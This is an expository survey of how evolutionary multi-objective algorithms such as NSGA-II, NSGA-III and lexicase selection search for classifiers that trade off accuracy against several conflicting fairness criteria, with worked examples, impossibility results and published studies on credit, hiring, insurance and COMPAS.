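# Evolutionary search for machine learning models that must satisfy several fairness criteria: published applications and findings

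## What the fairness criteria require and why they conflict

In an evolutionary search for fair models, an algorithm starts with a population of candidate models, makes altered copies of them, keeps the better ones and repeats. The aim is a model that predicts well and is fair by several measures. Researchers have applied the method to standard classification data, law school admissions, hiring and insurance premiums. The search is hard because the fairness measures conflict with each other, and often with accuracy.

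Lending rules that each have some claim to be fair can give loans to different people and earn different profits. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to compare four rules for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. Using one cut-off for everybody, regardless of race, kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would have repaid found it much harder to get a loan than others who would have repaid. Lending to the same share of each racial group reversed that imbalance and kept 69.8% of the profit. Giving people who would repay the same chance of a loan in every group kept 92.8%, and a stricter rule that also equalised the chances of people who would default kept 80.2%.

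### Criteria that compare groups

Write $A$ for the protected attribute, a trait such as sex, race or age by which nobody should suffer unfair treatment. Let $Y = 1$ mean that a person is in fact qualified (the borrower would repay), and let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the person gets the favourable decision. Demographic parity, which many authors call statistical parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group:

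$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The parity gap is the absolute difference between two groups' selection rates. American employment practice uses a ratio instead. Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Parity has a practical advantage, in that nobody needs to know who was really qualified in order to check it. That is also its weakness. Hardt and colleagues point out that a lender could pick creditworthy people in one group and more or less anyone in the other, and still pass. This can happen without bad intent, simply because the lender has little data on one group. Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at the qualified and requires the same acceptance rate among them:

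$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates (TPR) across groups. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates (FPR), which extends the same condition to the unqualified, $Y=0$. Both criteria depend on a trustworthy record of $Y$. Records of loan repayment are fairly reliable, but a record of who deserved a job is less so when it is a past manager's opinion.

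These three are only the best known. *Mitigating Unfairness via Evolutionary Multi-objective Ensemble Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists sixteen group measures. Fourteen compare how often decisions are right or wrong in each group, and the other two compare only how often each group gets the favourable decision.

Parity and equal opportunity can conflict even when the decision-maker knows exactly who is qualified. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, with 50 qualified people in group 1 and 20 in group 2. A perfect classifier accepts exactly those 70 people, so its equal-opportunity gap is 0 and its parity gap is 30 percentage points. If the decision-maker instead requires parity and accepts qualified people first, the equal-opportunity gap stays at 0 only if they accept at least 50 people from each group, including 30 unqualified people from group 2, or accept no one.

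| Accepted in group 1 and group 2 | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Gap among the qualified (points) | Gap among the unqualified (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 (perfect) | 100% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 and 20 | 85% | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 35 and 35 | 85% | 0 | 30 | 18.75 |
| 50 and 50 | 85% | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |

Every rule with equal acceptance rates makes at least 30 mistakes in 200 decisions. The three parity rules in the table have the same accuracy and parity gap, but the first rejects 30 qualified people from group 1, while the last accepts 30 unqualified people from group 2. Accuracy and the parity gap alone therefore cannot distinguish these rules. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) raises this danger about studies that report a single fairness metric.

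The choice can also have later effects. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in which a university reaches parity by admitting underqualified applicants from a disadvantaged group. If those students then fail, their results become evidence against the next applicants from the same group.

### Criteria that compare individuals

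A group average can hide a great deal of arbitrary treatment inside the group. Individual fairness asks instead that similar people get similar outcomes. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this precise with a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast outcomes may change as people become less alike:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is the distance between people $x$ and $y$ for the task at hand, $M(x)$ gives the probabilities of each outcome for $x$, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With a yes-or-no decision and the simplest choice of $D$, two applicants at distance 0.1 may have chances of acceptance that differ by at most 0.1.

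Giving every applicant the same chance of acceptance satisfies the condition. Choosing $d$ is harder, because someone has to decide which applicants count as alike. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or civil rights organisation to propose the metric publicly and leave it open to revision. Their condition guarantees demographic parity only if the two groups, as distributions, are close together under $d$. If they are not, treating similar people similarly can produce unequal group rates.

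Counterfactual fairness replaces the comparison with other people by a comparison with the same person in an altered world. A person's outcome should be the same had their protected attribute been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give a condition that comes, in shortened notation, to

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}=y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid x, a)$$

where $x$ stands for the person's observed features, $a$ for their actual attribute and $a'$ for any other value it could take. The subscript on $\hat{Y}$ means setting the attribute to that value, holding the unobserved background causes fixed, and letting everything downstream of the attribute change as well.

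In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while people of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race but charges more for red cars overcharges that group. In a linear model, including race removes the unfairness, because the model can then separate the part of the colour preference that comes from race from the part that comes from aggression. So deleting the protected attribute, an approach known as "fairness through unawareness", can create the unfairness it is supposed to prevent.

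Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how the protected attribute affects all the other variables. Kusner and colleagues concede that data cannot in general refute such a model, even if the data come from experiments on every variable.

### From acceptance rates to premiums

An insurer does not accept or reject so much as set an amount, and the criteria change accordingly. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, define demographic parity for pricing as equal average premiums:

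$$E(\hat{Y} \mid D=a) = E(\hat{Y} \mid D=b)$$

with $D$ now the protected attribute and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted cost of a person's claims. They measure it by the ratio of the two averages, women's to men's, where 1 is parity. Equal opportunity becomes the same average premium among people with the same actual losses. Individual fairness limits how much two premiums may differ relative to the distance between the two policyholders. Counterfactual fairness asks whether a woman's premium would change if she were a man. If one group really does cost more to insure, parity makes the cheaper group subsidise the dearer one. Irish private health insurance does this on purpose, with uniform premiums within each plan.

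When a model predicts amounts, requiring equal averages across groups is fairly weak, since one group's premiums could be bunched together and the other's spread widely around the same mean. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses a stricter version that compares the whole distribution of predictions in each group. The approximate form allows the Wasserstein distance between the distributions to be up to a chosen tolerance. This distance is roughly how far one group's predictions would have to shift to match the other's.

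### What the impossibility results exclude

The conflicts in the table come from one fact, that 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 are qualified. These shares are the base rates. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a short proof that parity and equalised odds cannot both hold when base rates differ, unless the classifier is useless. A group with base rate $p$ has an acceptance rate of $p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR$. If both groups share the same TPR and FPR, equal acceptance rates require

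$$(p_0 - p_1)(TPR - FPR) = 0$$

A model can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if the groups have the same base rate or the model accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, as a coin toss would. In an invented mortgage example, a third of 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of 2,000 young workers. A bank that approves 30% of each group without regard to who will repay satisfies both criteria. If it instead approves 70% of the good payers and 30% of the bad ones in each group, it approves 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young workers, which satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity.

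A different conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk label was right equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true, and that the disparity ProPublica found is hard to avoid when the label is right equally often for both groups.

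Her argument needs one more quantity, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that turn out right. In a group of $n$ people, a model correctly marks $n \cdot p \cdot TPR$ as positive. For each of these it wrongly marks $(1-PPV)/PPV$ others. Dividing the wrong marks by the $n(1-p)$ people who are really negative gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot TPR$$

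If PPV is 0.8 and TPR is 0.6 in both groups, a group with a base rate of 0.5 must have a false positive rate of 0.15, and a group with a base rate of 0.2 must have one of 0.0375. No adjustment to the model can close that gap without changing PPV or TPR. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a high-risk label with equal PPV in both groups had to have unequal false positive or false negative rates.

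Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, meaning that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group are positive. The second is that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for truly negative people. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgment, so no search can find an exception.

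Most group fairness criteria fall into three families: equal score distributions across groups, equal score distributions across groups given the true outcome, and scores that mean the same in each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends earlier results by showing that when base rates differ between groups, no informative but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these conditions at once.

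### What stays open

These conflicts concern exact equality between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need it, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable depending on the use. When they allowed small differences in false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV, they found large sets of models that met all three conflicting conditions, even when base rates differed moderately. They confirmed this on five real datasets.

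That does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' further proof that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, because their theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, and five points is far from zero. With the COMPAS base rates, a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.6, Chouldechova's equation gives false positive rates of about 15.6% and 9.6%, a gap of six points.

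The equation may also explain why Bell and colleagues found that more models can be workable when places are scarcer. The gap in false positive rates is proportional to TPR, so at base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, cutting TPR from 0.6 to 0.2 shrinks the gap from 11.25 percentage points to 3.75. But at a TPR of 0.2, the model turns away 80% of the qualified people in both groups. That is tolerable when a tutoring scheme has few places, but much less so when a bank could lend to everyone creditworthy.

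Evolutionary algorithms suit the search for compromises between conflicting criteria because they can return a whole Pareto front of models, whereas optimizing a weighted sum returns one. Smola and Smola prove that whenever the groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite set of criteria exactly and still violate another, though the worst remaining violation shrinks as well-chosen criteria are added.

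### Why accuracy can fall, and where to intervene

Parity lowers accuracy whenever base rates differ, because even a perfect predictor then fails it. The 30 forced mistakes in the table are an example. Equal opportunity and equalised odds always permit a perfect predictor, so they lower accuracy only when prediction is imperfect. In the lending study, the scores predicted default less well for minority applicants. Equalised odds then required the lender to judge every group as inaccurately as the one hardest to predict, which is why it cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity.

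Discarding information can also make a model less accurate. Robertson and colleagues give the example of standardised test scores, which reflect both a student's prospects and their access to test preparation, which can vary with race. A model that relies less on the scores loses some information about both. Kusner and colleagues measured such a loss when predicting first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The typical error was 0.873 for a model using all the variables, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. These errors are measured against recorded grades, so whether the loss is real depends partly on whether those grades are correct.

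A developer can address fairness in the data, during training, or in the finished predictions. Removing or reweighting records before training can appear to work when it hasn't. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a hiring study in which resampling to equalise base rates seemed to achieve parity, but a check against audit data still found a disparity of about 10%. During training, a developer can set a limit on unfairness that the model must not exceed, or make fairness an objective beside accuracy. Hardt and colleagues adjusted the finished predictions, leaving the credit score unchanged and choosing a separate cut-off for each group. To satisfy equalised odds, they also had to decide some applications with scores between two cut-offs at random.

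## How evolutionary search handles several criteria at once

A developer who makes fairness an objective alongside accuracy soon has several models that are each best at something. The table below compares five models. The opportunity gap is the gap among qualified people, and lower is better in every column.

| Model | Error | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
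| B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of model $x$ on criterion $i$. Then $x$ dominates $y$ when

$$f_i(x) \le f_i(y) \text{ for every } i \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(x) < f_j(y) \text{ for at least one } j$$

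On error and parity gap alone, B dominates C and D dominates E. No model dominates A, B or D, so those three are the Pareto front. The choice among them depends on how much extra error a smaller parity gap is worth, which dominance does not determine.

Adding the opportunity gap as a third criterion puts E on the front, because E has the smallest gap and D no longer dominates it. The front is now A, B, D and E. C stays off because B is better on all three criteria. Apart from ties, an extra criterion can only add models to the front, since a model must then match or beat its rival on one more score to dominate it. Among 100 models with random and unrelated scores, about 5 would be on the front with two criteria, 14 with three, 44 with five and 82 with eight. The front grows more slowly when criteria tend to improve together and faster when they conflict.

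Researchers who want to compare whole fronts often use hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of models dominates, measured from a fixed bad point. Put the bad point at an error of 0.30 and a parity gap of 0.30. The region that A, B and D dominate splits into three strips with a total area of

$$0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.28 = 0.0344$$

C and E add no area because they already lie inside the region. Without B, the area would be 0.0294. Robertson and colleagues rescale hypervolume to between 0 and 1 to compare different datasets. Here, dividing the area with B included by the largest possible area, 0.09, would give 0.38.

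Which set of models has the larger hypervolume can depend on where the bad point is. With the bad point above, A and B together have a larger hypervolume (0.028) than D alone (0.0224). If we move the bad point to an error of 0.50, D alone has the larger hypervolume (0.0784 against 0.068). The order is the same for every bad point only if one set of models dominates the other.

### NSGA-II, step by step

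NSGA-II is the standard algorithm for finding such a front. Deb, Pratap and colleagues designed it to fix three faults that critics had found in earlier methods (*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, 2002). Those methods sorted candidates slowly, could lose good solutions between generations, and needed the user to set a parameter for how far apart the solutions should be.

The algorithm starts with $N$ random candidates. Each candidate is a list of numbers that determines a model, such as the depth and number of trees in a forest or the weights of a small neural network. The algorithm trains or runs each model and records its score on every criterion.

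The program then sorts the candidates into fronts. The first front is the Pareto front of the whole population. The program sets those models aside, finds the Pareto front of the remaining ones, and repeats this until no candidates are left. Judged on all three criteria in the table together, models A, B, D and E form the first front and C forms the second.

Dominance cannot separate models within a front, so NSGA-II prefers those in sparse regions. It measures sparseness by crowding distance. For each criterion, it lines up the front from best to worst and takes the difference between the scores of a model's two neighbours, $x^-$ and $x^+$, as a share of the front's whole range. It then adds the shares:

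$$d(x) = \sum_i \frac{f_i(x^+) - f_i(x^-)}{f_i^{\max} - f_i^{\min}}$$

For B the sum is 0.07/0.10 + 0.15/0.18 + 0.08/0.10, or about 2.33. A model at either end of the line has only one neighbour, and *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) notes that its distance is infinite. That applies to A, D and E. If the algorithm had to remove one model from the front, it would remove B, the only one without an extreme score.

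This rule keeps the front wide, but it also preserves useless models at its extremes. A model that makes the same decision about everybody has no gap between groups, so it can stay in the population until the end of the search. Boonen and colleagues found what looked like such a model on their front, one that charged every driver the same premium.

To choose parents, the program draws two candidates at random and takes the one in the better front. If both are in the same front, it takes the one with the larger crowding distance, and it breaks any remaining tie at random. It runs $N$ of these tournaments, and if the draws are independent, about 13% of the candidates never enter one. According to *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, Deb's own program avoids this by shuffling the population twice and pairing neighbours each time, so that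 every candidate enters exactly two tournaments.

Crossover mixes pairs of parents. In the version for bit strings in *Running Time Analysis of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022), the program cuts both parents at one point and swaps the ends with probability 0.9. The same swap works on model settings. A forest with depth 4 and 200 trees and one with depth 9 and 50 trees can produce a forest with depth 4 and 50 trees and another with depth 9 and 200 trees. Mutation then makes random changes, such as increasing depth from 4 to 5. Some versions omit crossover, including the one analysed in *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022).

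Finally, the program chooses which models survive. It scores the $N$ children, pools them with the $N$ parents and sorts all of them into fronts again. It keeps whole fronts, best first, as long as they fit within the population size of $N$. If $N$ is 100, the first front has 60 models and the second has 70, all 60 in the first front survive, and the remaining 40 places go to the models in the second front with the largest crowding distances. The survivors become the next population, and the cycle repeats until the computing budget runs out.

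Parents stay in the pool, so a good model does not disappear just because its children are worse. Boonen and colleagues write that this ensures steady improvement towards the true front, but that holds only while the first front fits into the population. If 150 of the 200 models are on it, crowding distance alone decides which 100 stay, and the program can drop a model and later admit one that the dropped model would have dominated.

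*Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* reports proofs that NSGA-II can find the complete front for two artificial benchmark problems on strings of $n$ bits. With a large enough population size $N$, the expected number of evaluations is at most of order $Nn\log n$ for one problem and $Nn^2$ for the other. These problems are much simpler than a search over classifiers. The front in a fairness study is the best set that the search found, and better models may exist.

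### Reference directions in NSGA-III

With many criteria, nearly every model ends up on the first front, so dominance no longer guides the search. Geden and Andrews (2021), in *Fair and Interpretable Algorithmic Hiring Using Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization*, add that crossover becomes inefficient in the larger space and diversity measures take longer to compute. Deb and Jain (2014), in the first part of *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm*, developed NSGA-III for problems with four or more objectives. It sorts candidates as NSGA-II does but replaces crowding distance.

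The user first chooses evenly spaced reference points, each with one coordinate per criterion and coordinates that add up to 1. With two criteria and four divisions, the points are (0, 1), (0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25) and (1, 0). The program rescales the scores to make the criteria comparable, draws a line from the ideal corner through each point, and assigns every candidate to its nearest line. It fills the last places in the population from the lines that have the fewest candidates. *Evolutionary Many-objective Optimization by MO-NSGA-II with Enhanced Mating Selection* (Chen and Chiang, 2014) describes the same method in a related algorithm.

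Suppose ten candidates are close to A, only B and D lie elsewhere, and the program has three places left to fill. With lines through (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), it selects one of the ten, then B, then D.

The number of points grows quickly with the number of criteria. MOEA Framework's documentation page *Class ReferencePointNondominatedSortingPopulation* gives it as $\binom{M+p-1}{p}$ for $M$ criteria and $p$ divisions. Four divisions give 5 points for two criteria, 15 for three, 70 for five and 330 for eight. But with five criteria and four divisions, every point has a zero for at least one criterion, so none represents a compromise among all five. A point with no zeros requires at least as many divisions as criteria, which for eight criteria means at least 6,435 points. The documentation also describes adding a second layer of points inside the first, which requires fewer points in total.

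NSGA-III's reference directions do not always help. NSGA-II performed better in a hiring study by Geden and Andrews, who suggest the reason may be that their six to eight criteria were correlated and the first front never filled the whole population.

### Why researchers search this way

Most training methods follow gradients, which show how a score changes when one weight in the model changes slightly. Group fairness measures based on yes-or-no decisions have no useful gradient. In a group of 50 people, a small change in a weight usually alters nobody's decision, so the slope is zero until one person crosses the cut-off and the acceptance rate jumps by two percentage points. Settings such as tree depth are whole numbers, so they have no slope either. An evolutionary algorithm needs only the scores, so it can work with any measure that a program can compute.

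Boonen and colleagues give this reason for using NSGA-II, but it only partly applies to their case. The ratio of two average premiums changes smoothly with the weights of the network that sets the premiums. Their counterfactual measure does jump, because it is a median across groups of similar people, and a tree-based method forms those groups again for each set of premiums.

A developer can also replace a measure that changes in jumps with a smooth one. In *Recycling Privileged Learning and Distribution Matching for Fairness* (2017), Quadrianto and Sharmanska used maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions, to compare the classifier's raw scores in two groups. This distance has gradients, so they minimised it with an ordinary gradient method. But it is only a proxy for the gap in acceptance rates, and a model can do well on one and less well on the other.

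The other common argument concerns weighted sums. A developer can add the criteria into one score with chosen weights and minimise the total. Srinivas and Deb (1994), who created the original NSGA, objected that this gives one answer that depends heavily on the weights, and that one designer's answer may not suit another. Repeating the search with other weights gives more answers, but it can still miss some. Take three models with scores (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) on two criteria. None dominates another. With weight $w$ on the first criterion and $1-w$ on the second, their totals are

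$$1-w, \qquad 0.6, \qquad w$$

At least one of $w$ and $1-w$ is always 0.5 or less, so no weights select the middle model. It lies in a non-convex part of the front, above the straight line between the other two models. If its scores were (0.4, 0.4), it would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

Weighted sums can also miss an option when the criteria are fairness scores. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for deciding whom to treat. It scores each rule on how differently the rule treats two groups and on how much the groups' results differ. The scores are (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5), and no weighting of the two criteria selects the middle rule.

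Methods other than evolution can also find the middle of three models that score (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) on two criteria. Bian and colleagues minimise the larger of the two weighted scores instead of their sum, a method called weighted Tchebycheff. With equal weights, the three models then score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, so this method picks the middle one. Quadrianto and Sharmanska point out that a developer can reach any part of a front by limiting one criterion, minimising the others and varying the limit. Both methods need a separate calculation for each weight or limit, whereas one evolutionary search returns many models.

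Choosing between two models at random can also fill a hollow in the trade-off front. If the criteria are error and a parity gap, one model might score (0, 1), another (1, 0), and a model in the hollow (0.6, 0.6). A lender could toss a coin for each applicant to decide which of the first two models to apply. The mixture's error would be the average of the two errors, and its gap would be at most the average of the two gaps, so it would score (0.5, 0.5) or better and dominate the model in the hollow. That model is therefore worth finding only if the lender refuses to decide by chance. Lenders have a good reason to refuse, since two identical applicants could get different answers.

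### What it means to enforce a criterion

A search that treats the parity gap as an objective favors smaller gaps but sets no maximum. Model A stays on the Pareto front with a gap of 0.20 because it has the lowest error. Most evolutionary fairness studies work this way, so their fronts can include models that would fail a legal test, and someone still has to exclude those models.

Discarding every model that violates a limit does enforce that limit. With a ceiling of 0.10 on the parity gap, B, D and E remain, and B has the lowest error of the three. Geden and Andrews discard after the search, dropping every hiring formula that fails the four-fifths rule for any group. This can leave no formulas at all, and three of their algorithms returned empty sets in some runs. The limit is also guaranteed only on the data the developer checks. A formula that selects 40% of men and 33% of women in those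 data has a ratio of 0.825 and passes. If it selects 40% of men and 31% of women in the next intake, the ratio is 0.775 and it fails.

A developer can instead apply the limit during the search. The second part of *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm* (Jain and Deb, 2014) extends NSGA-III to do this. Robertson and colleagues accept that doing so saves computation when the developer knows which limits are achievable. They think developers rarely know this when fairness measures conflict, and they note that a developer can still apply a limit after an unrestricted search. A restricted search also leaves most of the front unexplored, so developers don't learn what they would have gained from a slightly looser limit.

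Repair changes a candidate until it satisfies a constraint. In Geden and Andrews' formulas, each test has a weight, and the weights must add up to 1 and be multiples of 0.05 or 0.01. If crossover produces weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the program divides each by 1.2 and rounds, which gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. This guarantees that every candidate satisfies the constraint, because the constraint depends only on the weights. A parity gap cannot be repaired this simply because it also depends on the applicants. Repair can also distort the search. Geden and Andrews found that repaired children drifted towards the centre of the range, so they designed crossover and mutation steps that produce weights adding up to 1 without repair.

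Some developers rank the criteria instead. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization*, distinguish a ranking, which only gives the order of importance, from weights, which also express how much more one criterion matters. In a strict ranking, a lower criterion only breaks ties on a higher one. If parity comes first, D wins regardless of its error. Bian and colleagues use a less strict ranking. They find the front on two fairness measures and then take the member with the highest reward. In the table, D and E form the front on the two gaps, and D has the lower error, 0.22. This method excludes A despite its lower error of 0.15. A ranking doesn't guarantee any particular level of fairness, so the winner can still be quite unfair if all the candidates are.

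Weights can also be applied after the search. Robertson and colleagues first search with every criterion as a separate objective, then add up the scores with agreed weights and take the model with the lowest total. Weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on the three columns choose B, and weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 choose A, with no new search. The weights still set a rate of exchange between the criteria, so a low error can make up for a large gap. The problem with hollow fronts also returns, because no final weights will select the model at (0.6, 0.6), even though the search may well have found it. Robertson and colleagues say that a more complex formula could replace the sum, and Boonen and colleagues use one called TOPSIS, which favours models near the best scores and far from the worst. Yu and colleagues describe a drawback of leaving the choice to the end, which is that covering the front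 well enough to choose from it takes more computing as the number of criteria grows.

### How the method entered fairness research

The idea of a front of accurate and fair selection rules predates its use in machine learning. Geden and Andrews cite work by De Corte, Sackett and Lievens from 2010 and 2011 on Pareto-optimal systems for selecting employees, but object that it combined all protected groups into one minority category.

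Boonen and colleagues correctly cite Quadrianto and Sharmanska's 2017 paper as a successful use of NSGA-II in machine learning, though the use was limited. Quadrianto and Sharmanska applied NSGA-II's selection rule to 500 candidates over 50 generations, with mutation but no crossover. They also considered two other ways of solving the problem. One was the gradient method, which returned a single model for each choice of weights. They dropped the other because it tended to ignore the fairness limit in early tests.

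Each search had three objectives: the classifier's training loss, the size of its weights (a guard against overfitting) and the smooth distance between the two groups. Each search therefore had only one measure of fairness, which was equal true positive rates on the COMPAS reoffending data and equal accuracy on a set of census incomes. Quadrianto and Sharmanska wanted a front so that decision-makers could choose a point on it and be accountable for the choice. They simulated two people doing this. On COMPAS, the model chosen by the more lenient person had an accuracy of 62.6% and a gap in true positive rates of 13.5 points, compared with 63.7% and 25.7 points for an ordinary classifier of the same type.

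Boonen and colleagues' other example is a study by Robertson and colleagues, who used NSGA-II only for searches with accuracy and a single fairness measure, and NSGA-III for four fairness measures at once. Neither example therefore shows NSGA-II handling several fairness measures together, as Boonen and colleagues needed it to. Geden and Andrews' NSGA-II searches are closer to that case. They had three fairness objectives, for women, Black applicants and Latinx applicants, alongside three or five ratings of job performance, but all three fairness objectives used the same kind of measure.

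## Evolving the classifier itself

Quadrianto and Sharmanska's 2017 search mutated complete classifiers. Other groups evolved formulas and small neural networks between 2020 and 2024, and a group in Ireland evolved causal graphs in 2025. Because these searches change the model itself, they can optimize for any fairness measure that can be computed from the model's decisions.

### Formulas and lexicase selection

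Genetic programming evolves formulas or small programs. For example, a candidate formula might approve a loan when income divided by debt, plus half the years in the current job, is more than 4. Crossover swaps a piece of one formula for a piece of another, and mutation replaces a piece with a random one. A person can read the formula if it stays short.

*Genetic programming approaches to learning fair classifiers* (La Cava and Moore, 2020) proposed two ways to make such a search fair. The first adds unfairness as an objective to minimize and uses NSGA-II to sort the candidates. The second changes how the program picks parents, to account for people who belong to several protected groups at once. A formula can treat women and Black applicants each well on average and still treat Black women badly. Two sexes, four racial categories and three age bands produce 59 subgroups to check, counting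 those defined by only one or two of the traits. That would be far too many objectives for NSGA-II.

Lexicase selection looks at one constraint at a time instead. To choose a parent, the program puts the subgroup constraints in random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first constraint, then only the best of those on the next, and stops when one candidate is left or the constraints run out. It draws a new order for the next parent. Suppose three formulas have these levels of unfairness:

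| Formula | Women | Black applicants | Black women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.047 |

Selecting by average would always favor formula 3. Lexicase selection picks each formula a third of the time, because each is the best for one subgroup. Formulas 1 and 2 then stay available for crossover, which may combine their strengths. La Cava and Moore let the program define the subgroups as it ran, from intersections of the protected groups. They argued that this suits fairness because there is no natural limit to how many subgroups might matter.

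They ran 50 trials on each of four real datasets and compared the trade-offs between error and subgroup unfairness. The outside baseline was GerryFair, which trains a classifier as a game between a learner and an auditor that looks for the worst-treated subgroup. Genetic programming did well, but evolution contributed little. A random starting population that never evolved matched or beat the evolved ones, and the NSGA-II version with a fairness objective did no better than ordinary tournament selection. This may be because random formulas are already spread over many trade-offs, while selection narrows the spread. Crediting evolution with a good set of trade-offs therefore requires a comparison with a population that didn't evolve.

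### Neural networks with bursts of gradient training

In *Fairer Machine Learning Through Multi-objective Evolutionary Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) evolved neural network weights for accuracy and two conflicting fairness measures. Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the same framework much more extensively.

Both fairness measures start from a "benefit" $b_i$ for each person: 1 for a correct decision, 0 for a wrong rejection and 2 for a wrong acceptance. With $n$ people, a mean benefit of $\mu$ and a positive constant $\alpha$, individual unfairness is

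$$f_I = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\frac{b_1^{\alpha}+b_2^{\alpha}+\dots+b_n^{\alpha}}{n\,\mu^{\alpha}}-1\right)$$

Group unfairness, $f_G$, is the same sum with each person's benefit replaced by the average benefit in their group. For example, if $\alpha$ is 2 and ten people in two groups of five receive eight correct decisions, one wrong acceptance and one wrong rejection, $f_I$ is 0.1 regardless of who receives the wrong decisions. $f_G$ is 0 if both of those people belong to the same group and 0.02 if they belong to different groups. $f_I$ measures how unevenly mistakes spread benefits. It does not measure whether similar people get similar outcomes, because neither formula includes a distance between people.

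Each of the 100 networks in the population has one hidden layer of 64 units, and the program treats its weights as one long list of numbers. In each generation, it makes 100 new networks. Crossover gives each child weight a random blend of the two parents' weights, and mutation adds a little random noise. To make 30 of the children, the program takes the best network on each of the three objectives (prediction error, $f_I$ and $f_G$) and creates a child from it. It trains that child on that objective alone in ten short bursts of gradient training and keeps a copy after each burst. The other 70 come from parents that do well overall, and each gets one burst on an objective picked at random. The program scores all of them on validation data that isn't used in the gradient training. It then keeps 100 of the 200 old and new networks using SRA, a ranking method for many objectives, where other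 studies use NSGA-II.

A run lasts 200 generations, or about 20,000 short rounds of training. Zhang and colleagues did 30 trials on each of eight datasets, which cover reoffending (COMPAS), credit risk, credit card default, income, law school exams, school exams, bank marketing and occupations in the Netherlands. They compared the full search with versions that optimised accuracy alone, or accuracy and a single fairness measure.

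The full search had the largest hypervolume on all eight datasets. On COMPAS it reached 0.136, compared with 0.076 and 0.045 for the two-objective versions and 0.006 for accuracy alone. The only statistical tie was on German Credit, where the full search scored 0.047 and the version with accuracy and $f_I$ scored 0.045.

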